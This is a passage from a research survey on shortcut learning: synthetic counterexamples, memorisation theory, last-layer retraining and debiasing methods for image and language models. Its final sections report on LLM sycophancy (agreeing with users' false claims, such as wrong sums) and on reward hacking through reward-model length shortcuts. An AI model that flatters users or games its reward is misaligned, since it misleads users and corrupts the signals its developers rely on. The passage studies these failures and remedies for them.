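Qraitem and colleagues prove that no set of generated images can remove this possibility. Added images can change the proportions in the whole dataset, but the background still predicts the label among the real photographs. This is true even if the generated images are perfectly balanced. The proof shows only that the pattern exists in the data. A network might not learn it, either because it can't detect the traces or because the intended feature is easier to learn.

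Their remedy is to train a network first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real photographs, without mixing the two. They tested this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on a dataset of waterbirds, landbirds, large dogs and small dogs with matching backgrounds. Every method that used generated images used the same number of them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over several strengths of the shortcut.

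| Training data | Real test images | Generated test images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real images only | 30.6 | – |
| Real images, with generated ones to fill the small groups | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Real images, with a balanced generated set | 48.9 | 80.7 |
| Balanced generated set first, then real images | 72.6 | 89.2 |

Mixing real and generated images was still much better than using no generated images, so their artificial look did not cancel the benefit. Training on the generated images first and the real ones second worked better still, but accuracy was only 59.6 per cent in the reverse order.

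Ending training on real images, which suits a test on real images, cannot fully explain why the sequence works, because the same network was also the best on generated images. Qraitem and colleagues also found that networks trained on a mixture put real and generated images into separate clusters in their internal representations, while sequential training brought them closer together. In some generated pictures, networks trained on mixtures also focused on errors such as a dog's paw with three toes. Separate clusters show that a network can tell the two kinds of image apart, but not that it uses the difference to choose a label. A more direct test would be to pass some of the real photographs through the generator too, so that the artificial look no longer indicated which images had been added to balance the groups.

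An experiment with photographs of faces suggests another reason for the improvement. The task was to recognise smiling, and gender was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy averaged 58.9 per cent without generated images, 82.3 per cent after pretraining on a balanced generated set, and 69.6 per cent after pretraining on a generated set with the same imbalance as the real data. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from pretraining on more faces rather than from balancing them.

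In sequential training, the real photographs in the second stage still contain the original shortcut, so the network can learn it again. The first stage can also be unbalanced, because the generator does not always follow its instructions. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, a follow-up from 2026, keeps the two stages but adapts the generator to real images from each group, so that its output looks more like the original data.

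### Penalising attention to the edited pixels

In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) argue that traces left by image generation can stop accuracy from improving as the amount of generated data grows. Ordinary training gives a network the correct label but doesn't indicate which part of the image matters. But the program that edits an image can record where each pixel came from, called its provenance, with no extra effort.

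For an image with a repainted background, the program subtracts the original from the edited version, pixel by pixel. It then builds a mask M, which is 0 where pixels changed a lot and 1 everywhere else, which the program treats as the object.

Training then adds a penalty for relying on the edited part. The gradient of the network's score for the correct label y shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The method keeps only the gradient on edited pixels and adds up its squares:

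penalty = ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f_y‖²

Here f_y is the score, ∇f_y is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The total training loss is the usual classification loss plus α times this penalty. If the score hardly depends on the repainted background, neither the scenery nor traces the generator left there can help the network much.

The method also works with images that combine parts of two photographs. The program already has a record of which photograph each pixel came from, and the penalty discourages the network from using one photograph's pixels to recognise the object in the other. Nagano and colleagues report that it helped with image classification and with locating objects and actions without detailed labels.

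The penalty depends on an accurate mask. If the generator leaves part of the background unchanged, the program counts that part as the object, and the failed edits in Alavi's experiment show how often this could happen. If the generator alters the object, the penalty discourages the network from using the altered part, which may be the part that identifies the object. Traces on pixels that the mask assigns to the object can also still serve as a shortcut. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so even when the penalty is low, a completely different background could still change the network's answer.

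The method also cannot directly replace Qraitem and colleagues' remedy. Their images come entirely from the generator, so there is no original photograph to subtract and no record of which pixels belong to the animal.

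## Why a learned bias can survive the added data

Added examples can fail because they miss a shortcut, have wrong labels or look artificial. But a shortcut can also survive counterexamples that are realistic and correctly labelled. The model may memorise them as exceptions. Training may favour the shortcut even though the intended feature predicts every label. The model may also never have learned the intended feature, or may have learned it without using it in its answers. These explanations overlap, but they imply different things about what kind of extra data would help.

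### Memorised exceptions

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour. They reweighted the training examples to balance the groups.

Larger models had better average accuracy but did worse on the rarest groups. On CelebA, the smallest network got 12.4 per cent of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6 per cent in testing. The largest networks made no training errors, yet got more than 60 per cent of the worst group wrong in testing. They had fitted every blond man in the training set using details that did not help them recognise other blond men. On Waterbirds, the best small model got 26.6 per cent of its worst group wrong, compared with 42.4 per cent for the best model large enough to fit every training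 image.

Sagawa and colleagues propose that a large model tends towards whichever solution requires less memorisation. Their artificial dataset has 3,000 examples, of which 300 contradict the shortcut. The shortcut is almost noiseless, while the intended feature is so noisy that even the best rule based on it would get about 16 per cent of the examples wrong. A model therefore has to memorise 300 exceptions if it follows the shortcut and about 476 if it follows the intended feature. Large models relied on the shortcut, and their worst-group error levelled off at around 55 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent for the best small model. Large models did better than small ones on a balanced dataset, where following the shortcut would mean memorising 1,500 examples.

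They prove a version of this for a linear model with many noise features, which it can use to memorise individual examples. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of counterexamples and σ² the variance of the noise. The squared size of the weights needed to fit the data is

using the shortcut: at most a + bk/σ²

using the intended feature: at least cn/σ²

where a, b and c are constants. Long training favours small weights, so the shortcut wins when k is a small enough part of n.

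Giving the counterexamples more weight does not change this comparison, because a face that counts fifty times in training is still one face to memorise. In the theory, a model that can fit every example reaches the same solution with or without reweighting. Discarding aligned examples does change it. Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA to 3.4 per cent of its size, with groups of equal size, and a large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent. Its average error was 11.1 per cent, about the same as that of the small network trained on all the data.

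New counterexamples should have a similar effect, but only if they differ from one another, so that each is another exception to memorise. This may partly explain why Zhou and Bansal gained so little by repeating MNLI examples.

### How pretrained models use rare counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained models can generalise from the few counterexamples that occur naturally in a dataset instead of memorising them. They counted 727 pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis is in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow. McCoy and colleagues had found only 261 contradicting pairs, so the two searches must have used different criteria.

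After training on MNLI, a BERT model with no pretraining scored 49.9 per cent on HANS, which is no better than guessing. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5 per cent, and RoBERTa-large, which is bigger and was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1. Tu and colleagues tested whether counterexamples in MNLI were responsible for the pretrained models' higher scores by removing non-entailed pairs, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Removing a small fraction of the training data this way brought most of the pretrained models close to chance on HANS, while removing as many random examples did not.

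The models learned these counterexamples late. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on the counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Accuracy on similar pairs outside the training set also rose during this time, so BERT was not just memorising. Someone who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the counterexamples have had their full effect.

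The result was different on a second task, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), in which models judge whether two questions mean the same thing. QQP contains only 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. The challenge set PAWS consists of harder pairs of this kind, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. On PAWS, pretrained BERT scored 36.1 per cent, lower than the 40.6 per cent of BERT without pretraining, and RoBERTa-large scored 39.5 per cent.

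Tu and colleagues then trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each challenge set. The models quickly reached 100 per cent accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach 90 per cent on PAWS. Sentences in PAWS average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS. So the number of counterexamples a model needs depends on what it must understand to classify them correctly, as it did in the artificial tasks.

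Training BERT on QQP and related datasets together raised its PAWS score from 36.1 to 45.9 per cent. The score fell to 38.2 when Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, but only to 44.3 when they removed 228 random examples. The extra data mainly helped BERT learn more from the counterexamples it already had. Generic data may therefore complement targeted counterexamples without replacing them.

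Larger language models did better on HANS here, but larger image models did worse on the rare groups in the image experiments. One likely reason is that the larger language models also had better pretrained features, while the larger image models had more capacity to memorise but no additional pretraining.

### Why training can prefer a shortcut to a perfect feature

The memorisation argument assumes that the intended feature is noisy. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why a model may use the shortcut even when the intended feature always predicts the correct label.

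The argument begins with a known property of gradient descent, the usual training procedure. If a linear classifier can label every training example correctly, long training with cross-entropy moves it towards the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

Consider a classifier with two features. Let x be how strongly the intended feature points to the correct label, and suppose that x is always positive, so the feature is never wrong. Let s be +1 when the shortcut is right and −1 when it is wrong. With weights w and v, the margin is

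m = wx + vs

and training looks for the smallest w² + v² that makes m at least 1 for every example.

If x is 1 for every example, the aligned examples require w + v ≥ 1 and the counterexamples require w − v ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w = 1 and v = 0, so the classifier gives the shortcut no weight, even if the shortcut is right 95 per cent of the time.

Real examples vary in difficulty, however. Suppose that x is 0.5 for the hardest aligned example and 2 for the hardest counterexample. Using the intended feature alone now requires w = 2, for a total of w² + v² = 4. But w = 0.8 and v = 0.6 also give both examples a margin of 1, with a total of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Training therefore favours the second solution, which fails on a new counterexample with x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

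The table shows what happens when the training set also contains harder counterexamples.

| x of the hardest counterexample | Weight on intended feature | Weight on shortcut | Margin of a new counterexample with x = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Adding a thousand more counterexamples with x = 2 would not change the solution, because they already have a margin of 1, but adding a single one with x = 0.5 removes the shortcut completely. This case is idealised, since a larger model could also memorise that one example, but it shows that adding many counterexamples to a dataset can have no effect.

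Counterexamples are likely to be easier than aligned examples simply because there are fewer of them, and a small sample contains fewer unusual cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit handwritten digits by the intended feature grew with the number of digits. They call the resulting difference a geometric skew. If r is the size of the weights needed for the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed for the whole dataset, the weight on the shortcut satisfies

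1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

In the first row of the table, r is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which gives loose bounds of 0 and 3. When the counterexamples are as demanding as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the upper bound is 0.

They also describe a statistical skew, which depends on the number of examples. Early in training, the push towards the shortcut is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. This value is 0.9 when p is 95 per cent and zero when p is 50 per cent. Even if the maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut, the classifier's early reliance on it fades extremely slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time.

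To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a matching shortcut and the other with a misleading shortcut. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the misleading copies ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, but neural networks trained on this set relied more on the shortcut. By the same reasoning, repeating or reweighting counterexamples can help in practice, because real training stops long before it reaches the theoretical limit.

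### Changing the loss instead of the data

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) connect the maximum-margin preference to memorisation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with a shortcut, an intended feature that always predicted the label, and 298 random noise values. The shortcut matched the label 90 per cent of the time and was ten times as large as the intended feature, so it needed only a tenth of the weight to contribute the same margin.

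The model labelled every training example correctly but got less than 40 per cent right on test data where the shortcut gave the wrong label 90 per cent of the time. It was right on about 90 per cent of the aligned test examples, where the shortcut gave the correct label, and about 30 per cent of the conflict examples, where it did not. During training, it had used the shortcut for the aligned examples and memorised the rest by their noise. The model's size was not the cause, because it had fewer weights than training examples.

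Puli and colleagues therefore changed the loss to penalise very large margins as well as small ones. A model that relies on a shortcut has larger margins on aligned examples than on counterexamples. The new loss discourages this difference by pushing all margins towards the same value. One version, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the model's output.

With this penalty and no added data, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8 to 81.4 per cent on CelebA, from 70.8 to 80.5 on Waterbirds and from 60.1 to 69.9 on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments. These are averages of only two runs. The argument also assumes that the intended feature determines every label, but when some examples are ambiguous, a model should not be equally confident about all of them.

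On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and the penalty on large weights changed standard training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Researchers who carefully tune a remedy but not the baseline could therefore mistake a gain from tuning for a gain from the added data.

### Features that a network has learned but does not use

A network can rely on a shortcut and still represent the intended feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

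| Training images | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---:|---:|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network that had never seen a counterexample recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had the information needed to recognise the birds, but the background overrode that information. Pretraining on ImageNet probably supplied much of it.

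Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a network from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top image was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut. The bottom image determined the label. Depending on the version of the task, it showed one of two digits that were harder to tell apart, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the shortcut always matched the label in training, the network misclassified every example in its worst group. They then used balanced data to fit a simple classifier to the network's internal features. This classifier identified the bottom image with high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When 1 per cent of the network's training images were counterexamples to the shortcut, the classifier was highly accurate for all three.

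So in the hardest case the network had not learned the intended feature well, and in the others it had learned the feature but did not use it. Min and colleagues had considered both possibilities for BERT.

Getting a network to use a feature it already represents can be very cheap. The last layer of a network computes a score

f(x) = w · φ(x) + b

where φ(x) is the list of features from the earlier layers. The method of Kirichenko and colleagues, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps φ fixed and learns new values of w and b from a small set with equal groups. They found that this set should consist of examples the network has not already trained on. A likely reason is that the network may have memorised its training counterexamples, and their features would then make the old solution look better than it is.

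Last-layer retraining helps explain why a few hundred counterexamples can be enough and why more may add little. Little remains to be learned if the useful features already exist, but no choice of the last-layer weights w can create missing ones. This fits Alavi's poor result on cats and dogs after retraining only the last layer. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that DFR can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to shortcuts.

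### Shortcuts inside models that seem to have been corrected

A model can give better answers and still retain information about the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily they could extract known biases from the internal representations of language models. The more strongly a training method pushed a model towards unbiased predictions, the more information about the bias its representations contained.

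A model can represent word overlap without treating it as evidence of entailment, and may even need to detect the overlap to handle such pairs differently. The finding therefore means that the shortcut was still available to the corrected models, not that they still used it. Later training on biased data could plausibly lead them to use it again. Mendelson and Belinkov studied methods that act on a model's predictions, and counterexamples may affect its representations differently.

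### Adding data compared with other remedies

The main alternatives, such as group DRO, keep the original examples but change how much each one influences training. Just Train Twice (JTT), which needs no group labels for training, trains one model, then gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong when training a second. Product of experts and confidence regularisation reduce the influence of examples that a shortcut model can solve.

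In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) compared these methods using the same BERT model. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its first two columns are averages over MNLI, QQP and FEVER (a fact-checking dataset). Each challenge set contains examples on which a known shortcut fails.

| Training method | Ordinary tests | Challenge sets | HANS only |
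|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 87.8 | 50.7 | 62.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 63.2 | 72.5 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 61.0 | 69.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 87.2 | 62.3 | 71.9 |
| JTT | 86.8 | 62.2 | 71.8 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 87.0 | 62.8 | 72.3 |
| InterpoLL | 87.4 | 67.1 | 75.6 |

The established methods all raised accuracy on the challenge sets by 10 to 13 points. DFR did almost as well as group DRO, although it changes only the last layer. Korakakis and colleagues argue that most existing methods, including synthetic augmentation, mainly improve this layer and leave the representations largely unchanged.

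Their own method, InterpoLL, is a form of augmentation that does not write any new text. A small model first identifies likely counterexamples by getting them wrong. For each remaining example i, the method picks a likely counterexample j with the same label and mixes their representations:

z = (1 − λ)φ(xᵢ) + λφ(xⱼ)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. This dilutes the shortcut while keeping the label. InterpoLL had the best results on the challenge sets, but the comparison comes from the researchers who designed it, and it still depends on finding suitable counterexamples in the original data.

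The table includes no synthetic counterexamples, so they can only be compared roughly with the methods it lists. McCoy and colleagues' 30,000 added examples gave BERT a perfect score on HANS, far above any method in the table. But when they withheld the tested sentence types, average accuracy over aligned and conflict types rose only from about 55 to 65 per cent, about the same gain as group DRO's. Added examples may therefore have a large advantage on the patterns they contain and little or none on others.

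*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared augmentation with other remedies more directly, using image datasets with little data and very strong shortcuts. The augmentation method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), makes small changes to images to reverse a model's prediction, then adds the edited images to the training set. CFKD improved accuracy more consistently than group DRO, DFR and two methods that suppress the shortcut inside the network.

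New counterexamples should help most in this setting, where there are so few real ones to reweight. This setting resembles the small-data end of Feder and colleagues' simulation, in which even flawed edits did better than reweighting. However, the comparison is not entirely neutral, because Bender helped develop CFKD. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the shortcut, whereas researchers usually apply it from the start.

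Most of these methods require a group label for each example, but automatic labelling performed poorly in these experiments on complex features and very small groups. The validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings, also contained too few counterexamples for a reliable choice. Some synthetic or newly collected counterexamples may therefore be more useful for validation than for training.

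Choosing a less biased part of the existing data is not a dependable substitute. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used ten datasets to test five ways of scoring examples and five rules for selecting them. Favouring difficult examples sometimes weakened the correlation between shortcut and label, but this did not reliably make the models more robust. On Waterbirds, smaller random samples lowered worst-group accuracy much more than average accuracy. A random sample has fewer counterexamples and keeps the original imbalance, unlike the balanced subset that worked for Sagawa and colleagues.

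Recent methods still build on the idea that the model already contains the useful features. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for likely counterexamples by comparing how several pretrained models group the same data, then retrains only the classifier. The paper also points out that the shortcut people label may not be the one the model uses, which is a problem for targeted augmentation too.

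### Whether to balance everything

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a dataset so thoroughly that no simple feature predicts the label is neither feasible nor desirable.

Balancing single words is not enough, because models can use combinations of words. For example, a dataset might contain the positive reviews "good" and "not bad" and the negative reviews "bad" and "not good" in equal numbers. Each of the three words occurs equally often with both labels, but each two-word phrase still predicts its label perfectly. These phrases are legitimate evidence, but an accidental phrase could be just as predictive. One could also balance pairs of words, then longer combinations, but a model couldn't learn the task from a dataset in which no combination predicts the label.

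Their other objection is that some correlations contain common sense and knowledge of the world. Waterbirds do live near water, so the background is useful evidence when the bird is blurred. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) supports part of this argument. It proves that, for a form of linear regression, reducing reliance on a spurious feature trades off against reducing error on ordinary test data. A model that ignores the background may therefore do worse wherever the usual correlation holds.

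These arguments are strong against balancing everything but weaker against adding counterexamples to a chosen shortcut. Alavi's partial-coverage rule allows some shortcuts to remain as long as the intended feature outweighs them. The maximum-margin example needed one sufficiently hard counterexample rather than equal numbers of aligned and conflict examples. Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models could learn from a small, unbalanced minority if it contained the relevant patterns.

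The objection about world knowledge is harder to answer because the answer depends on where people will use the model. A bird classifier for ordinary wildlife photographs may reasonably use the background, but one meant to detect birds outside their usual habitat should not. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest giving models richer context, letting them decline to answer, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets and more on instructions or a few examples. The last suggestion keeps a model from learning shortcuts from a large fine-tuning set, but it does nothing about those the model already learned in pretraining.

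## Synthetic counterexamples in large language models and reward models

People often use large language models without fine-tuning them for a particular task. But developers still fine-tune many of them on labelled examples and human preferences, and both kinds of data contain shortcuts.

### Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples

Customers of a closed-source model can usually choose their own training examples but not change the training procedure, which rules out methods such as group DRO. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned three such models on 10,000 pairs from SNLI and compared them with smaller models trained on all 550,000 pairs. DeBERTa-large was the best of the smaller models.

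They tested each model on SNLI and on eleven sets of NLI pairs from other sources. Six of these sets count as harder because the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70 per cent on them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | SNLI training pairs | SNLI | Harder tests | Easier tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
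| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

The larger models beat DeBERTa-large by at least 11 points on the harder tests, using less than 2 per cent of the training data. Stacey and colleagues conclude that models like DeBERTa and RoBERTa are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. That criticism would apply to most of the NLI experiments on added examples. However, the larger models also had much more pretraining, which may have included some of the test pairs, so their size may not be the main reason they did better.

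However, fine-tuning itself raised accuracy on SNLI but lowered it on the harder tests, by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. The models may have learned SNLI's shortcuts, but the harder tests are difficult for many reasons and do not isolate any one shortcut.

To reduce this loss without enlarging the training set, Stacey and colleagues replaced up to 500 pairs for each of the three labels. Some replacements were SNLI pairs that the fine-tuned model had found difficult. Others were new pairs written by the original model. These were either short and simple, or had a four-sentence premise and a hypothesis that depended on several parts of it. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The last column gives the share of 50 inspected pairs whose labels seemed wrong.

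| Replacement pairs | Harder tests | Easier tests | Doubtful labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.6 | 79.6 | 4% |
| Pairs the model got wrong | 59.4 | 78.6 | 54% |
| Pairs the model was least certain about | 61.1 | 80.3 | 24% |
| Short, simple generated pairs | 58.8 | 83.3 | 4% |
| Long, complex generated pairs | 60.9 | 82.2 | 12% |

Complex generated pairs helped on both the easier and harder tests, while simple ones helped only on the easier tests. The complex pairs' labels needed checking, however. Stacey and colleagues had the model label each pair eight times and kept only the pairs for which all eight labels agreed. Without this filter, accuracy on the harder tests was about 2 points lower. Replacing fewer training pairs sometimes worked better than replacing more.

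Complex pairs also raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder tests, from 65.9 to 68.7 per cent, but lowered Command R's from 59.5 to 58.2. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were both more accurate on these tests before any fine-tuning.

### Word overlap and other old shortcuts in newer models

Stacey and colleagues did not test on HANS, where small recent models can still do badly. In the 2026 paper *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3 per cent on HANS with a few examples in its prompt, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

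A larger model can also still learn the overlap rule. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) further trained Llama-2-7B on model-written pairs chosen so that full word overlap always meant entailment. Accuracy fell towards zero on examples where the broadest overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Randomly chosen model-written pairs did not consistently lower accuracy on HANS, although training on original MNLI pairs usually gave better results. About 92 per cent of the generator's full-overlap pairs were labelled entailment, compared with 90 per cent in MNLI, so the synthetic data had almost the same correlation as the original.

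Stronger models do very well on a related test, in which they judge whether a conclusion follows logically from two premises. The shortcut is to judge by whether the conclusion is believable. For example, "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged validity correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. The answers of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, matched believability 14.5 points more often than they matched validity. These results suggest that the strongest models could also handle HANS, but this report has no HANS scores for current frontier models.

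MNLI's other shortcuts still help large models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from NLI pairs and measured how much of a model's accuracy above chance remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

A model that still does well after losing so much information may be using cues such as negation words. GPT-4o kept 56 per cent of its performance on MNLI but only 26 per cent on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49 and 25 per cent. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception. It kept 43 and 38 per cent, but was tested on only 400 items per task.

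The models might have seen MNLI in pretraining. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs from text published after 1 September 2026. When they removed the nouns, all eight large language models kept more of their performance on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written without its usual cues. The advantage reversed when they removed function words, which include many of those cues, and left the nouns and verbs.

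So these models can use the shortcuts without any fine-tuning on MNLI, but they may not rely on them when the whole sentence is available. A model might use a negation word only because the nouns were removed. Measuring how much it relies on the shortcuts in intact sentences would require conflict examples like those in HANS.

### Agreeing with the user

In a conversation, a model can use the user's opinion as a shortcut. Sycophancy is the tendency to give the answer a user seems to favour, even if it is wrong. Wei, Huang and colleagues studied this tendency in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), using PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, versions of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions.

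Larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions repeated the user's view more often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no agreed answer. All the Flan-PaLM models also tended to agree with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user claimed to agree with them. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest model almost always rejected such sums.

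Wei and colleagues made training examples in which the user's opinion does not determine the answer. They turned labelled texts from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then put each claim into a fixed template with an invented user who agrees or disagrees with it. In one example, a 69-year-old linguistics professor disagrees with the claim about the film, but the correct answer is still to agree with it. In other examples the user is right, so a model cannot succeed by always contradicting the user.

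This works only if the model can tell whether the claim is true. Otherwise, the correct answers are effectively random for it, and it may learn to answer randomly whenever a user gives an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore took 100,000 examples, removed the opinions and asked each model whether the claims were true. For each model, they discarded the examples it had judged wrongly, so each had its own training set. They mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and fine-tuned for 1,000 steps. This took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model.

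On the questions without agreed answers, the models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10.0 per cent less often. The larger models also became almost perfect at rejecting the false sums, even when the user agreed with them. Neither kind of question appeared in the added data, so these improvements are evidence of transfer. Wei and colleagues found no loss on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

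The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead began to agree with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had passed the filter mostly by chance and could not distinguish true claims from false ones. Filtering changed the answers of a model with 62 billion parameters from erratic to nearly perfect. As in the image experiments, counterexamples did not help when the model could not recognise the relevant feature.

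All the sums were false, so a model that always disagreed would also have achieved the near-perfect scores, with 100 per cent. HANS avoids this weakness by including aligned examples. Wei and colleagues considered adding correct sums, but the models could not reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion. All the tests also used one prompt format and stated the user's opinion openly, so they do not show whether the training would help when a user only hints at an opinion or objects to an answer the model has already given.

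Later evidence on the method is limited. *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures* (Wang, 2024) reports that synthetic data made GPT-4o more accurate and less sycophantic, but the test had only 100 true-or-false questions.

### A suggestion that is right 70 per cent of the time

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five medical diagnoses. Some training cases included an early suggestion, which was correct 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 65.8 per cent on test cases without a suggestion, but adding a misleading one to the same cases lowered it to 37.0 per cent.

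The model was still easily misled even though 30 per cent of the training cases with a suggestion were counterexamples. But the suggestions were right in the other 70 per cent, and with five options, a suggestion unrelated to the diagnosis would be right only 20 per cent of the time, so they were still very informative. The experiment also doesn't separate what the model learned in fine-tuning from a tendency it already had.

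Gao and colleagues improved the result by changing the training objective instead of adding cases. Their method trains the model to give the correct diagnosis when an instruction tells it to treat suggestions as hypotheses, and makes that diagnosis less likely under a misleading instruction. The model receives no instruction at test time. Accuracy rose to 45.2 per cent on cases with a misleading suggestion and to 68.2 per cent on cases without one. But putting both instructions into an ordinary training prompt lowered accuracy on the misleading cases to 20.7 per cent, so the wording of instructions is not a reliable fix by itself.

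*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tells the model to use the shortcut during training. In one experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on this data lowered its accuracy on reviews where the pattern was reversed. Telling the model to rely on the pattern in the training prompts, but not in the test prompts, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Presumably the model learned to use the shortcut when told to, so its behaviour without the instruction changed less.

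### How length becomes a shortcut in reward models

A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a chat model to produce better ones. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other.

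People may prefer longer answers because they contain more information. If people choose the longer answer 80 per cent of the time, a reward model can match their choices 80 per cent of the time just by scoring longer answers higher. Bold type, bullet points and stock openings can become shortcuts in the same way.

A reward model's shortcuts do more damage when developers use its scores. Best-of-N, a common method, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, best-of-N selects long answers, and a chat model trained on the scores learns to write them. Developers call it reward hacking when the score rises without a matching improvement in quality.

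### Pairing answers with the wrong question

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, break such shortcuts by mixing answers from different prompts. Suppose a question about boiling an egg has a short, plain answer, and a question about resetting a router has a long one with bold headings. The method pairs both answers with the egg question and labels the short one the winner because only it is on topic. If both answers are paired with a question about taxes, the method labels them a tie. Nobody has to identify length or bold type as a shortcut, and no model has to write new text.

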